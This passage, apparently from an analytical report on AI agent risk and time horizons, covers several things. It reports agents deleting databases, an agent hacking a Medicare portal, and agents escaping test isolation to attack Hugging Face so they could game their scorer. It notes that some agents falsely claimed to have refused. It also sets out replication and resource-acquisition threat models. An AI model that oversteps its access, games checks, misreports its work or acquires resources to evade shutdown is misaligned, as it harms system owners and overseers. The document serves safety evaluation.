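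The agents' wide access in the Grigorev and PocketOS cases had more to do with thrift and default settings than with the length of a project. Grigorev put the new website on the same setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised against it. PocketOS's token gave access to the whole account because, as Abdelwahab admits, the easiest way to create one granted more access than the work required. Two cases are too few to refute the argument about long projects.

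Kaya and colleagues observe that in all three incidents, instructions failed to stop the agent, and a layer it couldn't reach saved the data. These cases don't show that most deleted databases can be recovered, because companies that lose everything may prefer not to disclose it.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), retells a developer's Reddit post about a less well-documented incident from July 2026. Claude Opus 5 ran a command that needs a scratch database, which the tool empties before using, but gave it the address of the live database. This affected all 22 tables. Much of the data was restored from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild parts of the site. A person could have made the same mistake in under a minute by pasting the wrong address.

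People also delete things by mistake. The Swedish broadcaster TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup for the deletion of a season of a reality show, according to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026). It denied reports from October 2026 that an AI agent was responsible, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). Editors had to cut the whole season again, and the premiere moved to 2027. If the backup had worked, recovering from the same mistake might have taken only an afternoon.

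### Testing whether agents recognize irreversible actions

If an agent can do irreversible harm in one short step, safety depends largely on whether it recognizes the danger before acting. Several recent benchmarks test this or a similar ability.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) looks for "harmful success", where a coding agent completes an ordinary task but causes damage along the way. In one case, the agent's script wiped the earlier entries from a log file. Of the benchmark's 150 cases, 51.3% involve deleting, wiping or truncating data. That isn't how often agents destroy data in normal use, since the researchers kept the highest-ranked cases from a larger pool. But the cases show that a time horizon can miss this kind of damage, because an agent may pass a task in which it also erased something.

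Kaya and colleagues cite SABER, a benchmark that scores coding agents by the state they leave their workspace in. Every model tested took harmful actions at a rate above 54%, and the rate hardly differed between models with 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. If that holds more widely, making models larger, which helps agents finish longer tasks, won't by itself make them more careful.

Agents may also destroy data as a shortcut. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents on repairing faults in servers and databases. A review of 515 logged trials flagged 27 actions, three of which were destructive operations on files. These included deleting a live copy of a Cassandra database's data and wiping a machine to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. The review didn't record which actions it had cleared, so the low count can't establish that the rest were safe.

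*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when not to act. In some tasks the agent can tell from the instructions and tool descriptions that it should stop, while in others it finds out only after it has started work. Some agents took the irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so a test that checked only their final messages would have counted those runs as refusals.

Even reading can be irreversible. A lawyer who reads an opponent's confidential letter can't undo having read it, and may have to leave the case. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, built 60 small worlds in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading the wrong record can prevent it from changing the fact it needs to change.

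Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and two other models read the trap record in between a quarter and three quarters of attempts. DeepSeek Flash rarely did. Most of the models that fell for the trap could work out what a record would lock, but they did so reliably only when reminded. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of their trap reads, and the same sentence on every record prevented most of them. No reminder helped the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini. Zhang's time-travel scenario is artificial, but the finding suggests putting warnings beside the dangerous step instead of in the opening instructions, which the agent may have read hours earlier in a long task.

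## Acquiring money, computers and access

The agent in the PocketOS case couldn't have deleted the database without the access token it found. An agent's money, computers and access limit how much damage its next action can do, so gaining more of them makes it more dangerous even if its skills stay the same.

Resources matter most in threat models where an agent keeps running after people want it stopped. A model needs computers to run on, and somebody has to pay for them or lose control of them. In its 2024 protocol, METR noted that some extreme risks depend partly on AI systems being able to "robustly acquire, pay for and maintain their own GPUs at scale". (GPUs are the graphics processors that run large models.)

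Suppose an agent runs as N copies on rented computers. Each week, every copy earns m times what its computing costs, and the copies spend all the money on running more copies. Meanwhile, people find and shut down a share s of them. The number of copies a week later is:

N′ = m × (1 − s) × N

If m is 1.1 and nobody shuts any copies down, the number of copies doubles in a little over seven weeks. If people shut down 10% of the copies each week, the number falls by 1% a week, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. The copies are equally skilled in both cases, but in the second they can't keep all their computers.

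An agent that breaks into computers doesn't need an income to pay for them. A worm, which is a program that spreads by itself, uses each computer it takes over to reach the next. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked experts how likely a worm attack was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. The median estimate roughly tripled when the experts assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

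### Budgeting, asking and taking

If a researcher gives an agent $500 of cloud credit to train a small model, the agent might make the credit last by testing on cheap machines and stopping bad runs early. METR's "resource limited" label covers this, but saving money this way isn't resource acquisition, because the agent gains no new resources.

If the credit runs out before the training ends, the agent needs more money to finish. It can ask the researcher for another $100, and the researcher can refuse. It could also find a colleague's card number in a shared folder and pay with that. Taking money without asking is the dangerous choice because no one gets a chance to refuse.

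Careful budgeting might add hours to the job for a person, while asking for $100 or typing in the colleague's card number takes a minute. Most of the extra human time therefore comes from the harmless behavior. Pass-or-fail scoring can reward theft, because an agent that takes the money finishes the model, while one that asks and gets no answer fails.

It isn't always obvious whether somebody has offered a resource. A settings file might contain a password because the company wants its agents to use it or because an employee forgot to remove it, and the file looks the same either way.

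### Renting computing power

Human completion time is a reasonable measure of barriers that consist of labor, such as setting up a server or finding a flaw in a program. Other barriers take almost no work to get past. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the price of one Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used for AI, at roughly $40,000. Ordering one takes five minutes, but someone without the money may never get one.

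Renting GPUs from a cloud provider involves several kinds of barrier. The times below are invented but plausible for a person renting a few machines for a month.

| Step | Labor | Waiting | What the renter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an account | 10 minutes | None | An identity document that the provider accepts |
| Pay a deposit | 5 minutes | None | A working card and enough money |
| Request access to GPUs | 10 minutes | 2 days | The provider's approval |
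| Set up the machines and start the model | 3 hours | None | Technical skill |

The labor adds up to 3 hours 25 minutes. On METR's early curve, an agent with a two-hour horizon would have about a 39% chance of completing a task of that length. But the curve comes from tests in which people and agents already had the accounts and machines they needed.

If the agent has only a 1-in-20 chance of getting past the identity check, the payment and the approval, its chance of renting the machines and setting them up is about 2%. A tenfold longer horizon would raise its chance of completing the three-hour setup to 82%, but its overall chance only to 4%. A few minutes of human help would raise the overall chance far more. If a criminal lends the original agent an approved account with money in it, only the setup remains, and the chance is about 41%.

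These checks may be weaker than they look, because an agent could apply to many providers. If it had a 5% chance of passing each provider's checks and applied to 20 that decided independently, it would have about a 64% chance of getting past at least one. Providers that share information about fraud would be harder to get past. An agent could also hire or manipulate a person to open the account, which METR's protocol explicitly counts as acting autonomously. The checks therefore don't rule out resource acquisition, and their strength depends on the providers and on whether the agent can get a person to help.

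A human renter can wait the two days without effort, but an agent that people are trying to shut down has to keep running somewhere else during that time or arrange for something to restart it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* treats waiting as part of an attacker's "time horizon", which it defines as the whole period over which the attacker pursues a harmful goal, including preparation. A patient attacker can wait for a good opportunity and learn from failed attempts. This differs from METR's time horizon, because an attack spread over six months might take a skilled person only three hours of work.

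### RepliBench

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built RepliBench to measure the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. The benchmark has 20 evaluations in four areas:

- obtaining a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model
- obtaining computing power
- copying the model onto the new computers
- keeping access to those computers

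Its tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

In AISI's breakdown for the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models were best at obtaining computing power and money, and they struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them. Based on the rental example, we would expect nearly the opposite, because copying a model to a server is mostly labor, while obtaining money and computers usually requires someone's permission.

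This is probably because permission is hard to simulate. AISI says the tasks are simplified versions of the real actions and cautions that an agent might pass them and still fail outside the test. A mock identity check can show whether an agent produces convincing documents, but not whether a fraud department would close the account a week later.

An agent would also have to succeed in every area without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of success in each of the four areas, and the outcomes were independent, it would succeed in all four 13% of the time. AISI concluded that 2025 models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

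Models have improved a great deal since then, and one of the four areas is no longer much of an obstacle, because an agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need to steal weights that anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models it had tested were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Downloading the weights takes a person a few minutes of work, whether the model is harmless or dangerous.

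### Breaking into simulated networks

In a cyberattack, access is both a goal and a means of going further. AISI tests how far agents can get in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

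Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16. Pass-or-fail scoring would give Opus 4.6 a zero, even though an intruder halfway through a real attack may already have stolen passwords or taken over several machines.

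By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. That Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. In these ranges, the agents started with a foothold in the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms, and no staff defended the network. The ranges therefore measured how well an agent expands its access, but showed much less about whether it could break in or stay hidden.

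AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

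GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168 per solution. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At those prices, lack of money would not stop many attackers, but they would need a model without safeguards against hacking, which AISI had switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

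We can't infer how long a person would need from the agent's running time or from the five months AISI spent on construction. An evaluator can still learn a lot from Zero Energy, because the result shows what kind of network the agent can take over. The success rate rose from zero to 100% between two models in the same series, so a forecast based on a gradual rise in horizons could easily have missed the change.

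### Time horizons for hacking

Several researchers have applied METR's method to offensive security, the skills used to attack computer systems. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used five benchmarks whose tasks take experts from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and horizons were doubling about every five months.

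These were rough estimates. Peters (2025) acknowledged in a follow-up that November, *Extending cyber task horizons*, that most of the human times were estimated with help from AI instead of measured by timing professionals. All the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and such puzzles are only a small part of real hacking.

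Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, repeated the exercise in 2026 with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and a 50% horizon of about three hours for Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. That horizon is about a quarter of Cotra's estimate for Opus 4.6 on software tasks. Lyptus limited how much text the models could process, which may explain part of the gap.

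AISI measures 80% horizons on its own set of self-contained hacking tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that these horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The models succeeded so often without a limit on how much text they could process that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

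This evidence doesn't show that human completion time predicts success better in hacking than in other areas. AISI calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance", and *BRIDGE* fit hacking puzzles less closely than its original tasks. Time horizons in hacking have grown about as fast as METR's software horizons, but similar growth doesn't mean they predict equally well which tasks an agent will complete.

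Mythos Preview's results suggest that human completion time only loosely predicts an agent's success, even within cybersecurity. The model always completed AISI's longest self-contained task, which takes a person 12 hours. If its true success rate on such tasks were 95%, METR's early curve would predict about 92% on a 20-hour task. Yet it completed The Last Ones, which takes a person about 20 hours, in 6 of 10 attempts, even with a much larger text allowance. Moving through a network one machine at a time seems harder for an agent than the human completion time alone would suggest.

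Cyber ranges are therefore better evidence than time horizons for arguing that an AI agent is unable to hack a network. An evaluator can compare a range with the network under threat, and check whether the real network has defenders or gives the attacker a way in.

### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal.

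OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords. It also found no sign that the agent had deleted data or kept its access. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It notified Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the breach, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. The government then made the breach public, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI's response, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

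The time a person would need for the assigned task would have been a poor warning of the break-in. A person might summarize public figures on medical spending in an afternoon or spend two weeks on a detailed study, and neither task would seem to require breaking in. A person who needed unpublished figures would probably have spent ten minutes writing to the agency and then waited weeks for an answer, which might have been no. The obstacle was the lack of permission, and the agent was skilled enough at hacking to get around it.

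Evaluators would have had a more useful warning if they had asked whether the agent might try to get data it wasn't entitled to, which outside systems it could reach, and whether its safeguards were on. Its hacking ability also mattered, since the best models of mid-2025, with six-minute horizons on hacking tasks, would probably have been less likely to get in. Horizons can therefore help evaluators judge this danger, but the relevant measure is how long a human would take to do the break-in, which nobody had assigned to the agent.

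The breach also has features of both harm from success and harm from failure. It counts as harm from failure because it was a side effect of an acceptable task, but it required real skill. So a more capable agent can be more dangerous even when people give it only harmless tasks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

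These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk also works at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and those agents were often unreliable.

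Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this. The agents were trying to trick the program that scored their work, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. The agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

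An impossible task has no human completion time in METR's sense, because there are no successful attempts to average. An expert estimating from the description alone might have said four hours, the same as for a similar task with a real solution. That estimate would not have shown that the agents couldn't succeed by permitted means, which was the sign of trouble.

The agents also gained the use of one another's work, which a time horizon doesn't measure. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents took part in experiments that could have ruined their own chances but gave the group useful information. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The models OpenAI launched included GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt at Zero Energy. A test of a single agent can therefore understate what hundreds of agents can do once they find each other.

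Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent further escapes. Any rating of a task's danger depends partly on the assumption that an agent has only the resources its testers gave it, and the possibility of escape weakens that assumption.

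Task length may still matter, because a solvable task that is far too long for an agent may lead it to cheat, much as an impossible one can. If so, the risk depends on the task's length relative to the agent's horizon, and the same eight-hour task could be risky for a weak agent and safe for a strong one. Researchers could test this by giving agents short, long and impossible tasks in a sealed environment and counting how often they try to use accounts or machines they were not given.

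OpenAI may already have some of the data needed to test whether agents gain unauthorized access more often on tasks that take humans longer. It could estimate human completion times for a sample of the runs in its review. Two incidents picked out from billions of runs are not enough to show whether the pattern exists.

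## How easily errors are detected

An error becomes less dangerous only once somebody who can correct it finds out. OpenAI had a record of its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal within 54 days, but Services Australia, which could repair the portal, learned of it only after 83 days. A thief who found the same way in would have had 29 more days to use it.

Three quantities describe how detectable an error is:

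- p, the chance that someone able to correct the error notices it
- d, the delay before they notice
- c, the cost of checking the work divided by the cost of doing it

Human completion time tells an evaluator roughly what the work costs to do, which is only the bottom half of c.

### What a delay costs

If damage builds up while an error goes unnoticed, the expected harm from one job is:

E = e × (F + r × (p × d + (1 − p) × T))

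Here e is the chance that the job contains an error, F is the damage the error does immediately, r is the further damage per minute, and T is how long the error lasts if nobody notices it.

Suppose an agent updates the prices in an online shop, and one update in a hundred contains a wrong price that loses the shop $2 a minute. The expected loss per update is 2 cents if someone always notices the error after one minute and $864 if it always takes 30 days, although the agent makes the same number of mistakes.

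A small chance of missing an error can outweigh the benefit of detecting most errors quickly. If the shop catches 90% of wrong prices within a minute and the rest last a year, the expected loss is about $1,051 per update. The shop would lose less if it took a month to catch each error but missed none.

Fast detection doesn't help with damage that is already complete. When an agent deletes a database that has no backup, nearly all the harm happens immediately, so an alarm a minute later prevents almost none of it. If an agent leaks a password, fast detection may give the owner time to change it before anyone uses it.

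The cost of checking affects whether anyone does it. For the shop that takes a month to notice an error, a check that catches nine errors in ten is worth up to $778 per update, so the shop should pay a clerk to read the prices. But if c is close to 1, checking takes about as much effort as doing the job, and the owner gains little by giving the job to an agent.

Published figures for c are rare. For *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators designed and recorded 850 computer jobs, such as drawing a logo in one program and finishing it in another. Designing and recording a job took 4 hours on average, and reviewing it took 3.15 hours, which gives a c of 0.79. The recordings average only about 12 minutes, so reviewers spent roughly 16 times as long on a job as a person needed to carry it out. Checking a job can therefore take much longer than doing it, although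 an office would check less thoroughly than these reviewers, who were preparing a benchmark and went over each job several times.

### The argument that longer tasks are harder to check

A longer task usually leaves more output to read. It also involves more decisions that don't show in the final result, and a reviewer's attention may fade before the end. If all this is true, p falls and d grows as human completion time increases. (A long task may also contain more errors, but that is a separate matter from how likely a reviewer is to notice each one.)

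A long task doesn't always produce much output. An engineer may spend a week hunting for a fault and then fix it by changing one line. But agents can produce more than reviewers have time to read. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository and had AI models estimate how long each would have taken an experienced developer without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes added up to more than 24 hours of estimated work. If checking work takes a third as long as doing it, a reviewer would need a full working day to check that output.

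The effort needed to check work also depends on its context. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) analyzed 92,042 review comments on code changes proposed by agents. Of these comments, 6.5% mentioned existing code outside the change, and the odds of such a mention rose by 35% with each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. The same ten-line edit may therefore take more checking in a large project than in a small one. Farrag found a similar pattern for changes written by people.

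Hidden decisions are a problem in short tasks too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company an agent to do small tasks on the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

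In a later experiment, 12 other employees had about five minutes to decide whether each of an agent's answers was correct. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. Their accuracy hardly changed (77% compared with 73%). When they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The samples are small, but the display seems to have reduced the time needed for checking without raising p much.

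Some direct evidence suggests that attention fades. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of their assistant's output. It also cites interviews with 17 developers, who described checking samples of an agent's work and relying on rules of thumb. Sampling would make p fall with length, because a reviewer who reads up to 200 lines of each change sees all of a 17-line change but only 40% of a 500-line one.

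Reviewers don't give every change the same attention, though. According to studies cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-written changes get no review, while human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that projects accepted agents' security changes 15.8 percentage points less often than their other changes, compared with a gap of 4.3 points for human authors. Among large changes, security-related ones were still accepted 6.8 points less often, so size doesn't fully explain the difference. People look harder at work they recognize as risky, which gives some protection against a bad edit to a login page but much less against a mistake in a routine cleanup.

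AI judges are a cheaper alternative to human reviewers. Lù and colleagues tested them by swapping the instructions of two similar jobs, so that each recording showed a competent person doing slightly the wrong thing. On the harder items, the best judge, GPT-5.5, rejected 90% of the faulty recordings and accepted 72% of the correct ones, for about 40 cents each.

Length had little to do with which items were hard to judge. The median length was 122 steps for the harder items and 118 for the easier ones. The type of error mattered more than length. GPT-5.5 correctly identified 78% of failures to reach the main goal, but only 24% of harmful side effects. In one recording, the person completed the requested work but posted the update to a channel for the entire staff, and Claude Opus 4.7 judged it a success. The benchmark covers a narrow range of lengths, so a week of work could still be much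 harder to judge than 12 minutes of work.

Nobody seems to have measured how the chance that a reviewer catches an error changes with human completion time. Researchers could measure this by planting known errors in finished tasks of different lengths and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### The Riemann hypothesis, checked in minutes

The best counterexample to the argument comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. The release consisted of a four-page note and source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, with no accompanying paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

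The code was 17 million lines long, which would take 197 days to read at one line per second without sleeping. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the following day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it. One checker took 27 minutes 42 seconds and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes 15 seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026) ("The Riemann hypothesis reaches its finale").

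We can roughly estimate how long people would have needed to write the code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that an earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about stacking spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. At that pace, 17 million lines would take 680 work-years. AI-written proofs can be longer than necessary, and Hales mentions one that was pruned from 500,000 lines to 200,000. If the Riemann proof were shortened by the same proportion, it would still take about 270 work-years, or 540,000 hours. If an hour of computing cost as much as an hour of labor, c would be about one in ten million.

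Checking takes so little effort because Lean breaks a proof into tiny steps. Lean's kernel, a small core program, tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not. A longer proof has more steps, but they are no harder to test, and the kernel checks the last step as thoroughly as the first.

Long tasks therefore aren't always hard to check. They may still tend to be harder to check than short ones, because most have no equivalent of Lean's rules. For example, nobody can write down in advance everything that would make a company's new website correct.

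### What a proof checker does not check

In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, explains that a checker can confirm that an AI-written proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to judge whether the statement means what everyone thinks it means.

Buzzard gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's version also allows zero, which makes it false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement. People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

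Lean code can also prove less than a reader assumes. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and about 290 came with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean could easily have assumed the main theorem had been checked.

Checking the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check, because Lean's shared mathematical library already contained a version that experts had vetted. Volunteers then used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge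 had proved exactly that statement.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, once AI models had become good at looking for them. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. Breitner had not yet seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to.

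A proof checker also does not detect side effects, so code containing a correct proof could still damage the computer that compiles it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox before trying to compile it, because AI-generated code could in principle delete all the files on a computer.

### Two-minute decisions

A doctor can choose the dose of a blood thinner in two minutes. If the dose is slightly too low, the patient may have a stroke eight months later, and even then nobody can be sure the low dose caused it, because some patients on the right dose also have strokes.

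Suppose the right dose leaves a 2% chance of a stroke each year and the wrong one a 3% chance. A hospital would have to follow about 3,800 patients on each dose for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For any single patient, p is close to zero. Each dosing decision takes only two minutes, but an agent that made this mistake for 100,000 patients would cause about 1,000 extra strokes a year. A tenfold overdose is a much bigger error, but it is easier to catch because a pharmacist can see that the number is wrong.

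A second doctor could review the choice, but would need about as long as the first, so c is near 1. The review would also rely on the same incomplete information and could only add another opinion, rather than settle the question as Lean does when it checks whether a proof step is valid.

Errors in choosing research directions are also hard to detect. The head of a laboratory might choose between two projects in an afternoon and never learn what the rejected one would have produced. If the chosen project fails after a year, the idea may have been bad or just unlucky. METR's November 2026 update found models weaker at this kind of judgment, so agents may make more errors where people are least likely to notice them.

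### Code that passes its tests

Most software is easier to check than a dose but harder to check than a formal proof. Programmers write tests that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. METR has twice compared such tests with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the project.

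| Fault | 11 submissions that failed the tests | 4 submissions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, although four submissions are too few for a precise comparison. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair the code that passed. Untidy formatting is unlikely to cause harm, but the missing tests are more worrying because they make later mistakes harder to detect.

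The follow-up by METR (2026) was larger and used the projects' own reviewers. Four maintainers from three projects judged 296 AI-written changes addressing 95 issues, without being told who or what had written them. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for reviewers' inconsistency.

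After the adjustment, the models' scores were about 24 percentage points lower under human review than under the automatic tests. Maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some broke the project's style rules or were badly written, but others damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers.

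METR doesn't regard this as a fixed limit on the agents' abilities, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work. Newer models still have trouble with strict reviewers. *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 met maintainers' standards only 13.4% of the time on the hardest part of a June 2026 benchmark.

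The two METR studies weakly suggest that tests are more likely to miss problems when a task needs a longer code change. In the 2025 study, the human-written solutions changed more than 500 lines on average, and none of the four submissions that passed the tests was acceptable. In the 2026 study, the human-written solutions changed about 17 lines on average, and about half of the submissions that passed were acceptable. The models, reviewers and projects also differed, so length may not explain the difference.

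Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests for one particular solution, which can fail a different solution that works. This seems to have been rare in METR's 2026 study, where maintainers found only one case among the 27 issues they checked. Rejecting good work also matters less for judging danger than missing an error, because it wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't leave an error in the product.

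### How automatic scoring selects tasks

METR designs its time-horizon tasks so that a computer can score them, and acknowledges that success in most jobs can't be measured this way. Its suite can therefore include a month of programming if a program can test the result, but not a month spent advising a hospital on its dosing rules. As a result, the long tasks in the suite resemble the Riemann proof more than long work in general does. An evaluator might find no link between human completion time and detectability in the suite, because METR has left out the tasks whose errors are hardest to detect.

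An agent can also pass a task while doing damage that the tests don't measure, as the coding agent did when its script wiped old entries from a log file. A week-long horizon is therefore very weak evidence of how many errors a user would find afterwards, or how long finding them would take.

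## Whether longer tasks give agents more chances to do harm

The best argument that human completion time predicts accidents is a matter of counting. A longer job takes more actions, and an agent can slip on any of them. If each action has a chance p of causing harm, and the agent takes n actions, the chance that it causes harm at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

The term (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n actions go well. When p is 0.01%, the chance of an accident is 0.5% in a job of 50 actions and 39% in a job of 5,000, even though the agent is equally careful in both.

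Agents often fail at long tasks, which reassures an evaluator who relies on the inability argument. Under the counting argument, the same tasks are worrying because they give agents more chances to do harm. If that argument is right, a better agent may cause more accidents, because it keeps working where a weaker one would have given up.

Under this formula, though, long tasks are no more dangerous per hour of work than short ones. A hundred separate jobs of 50 actions also have a 39% chance of at least one accident, so splitting a big job into small ones wouldn't reduce the risk. Hours would predict accidents the way mileage predicts crashes. Someone who drives 50,000 miles a year is more likely to crash that year than someone who drives 500, but may be just as safe per mile.

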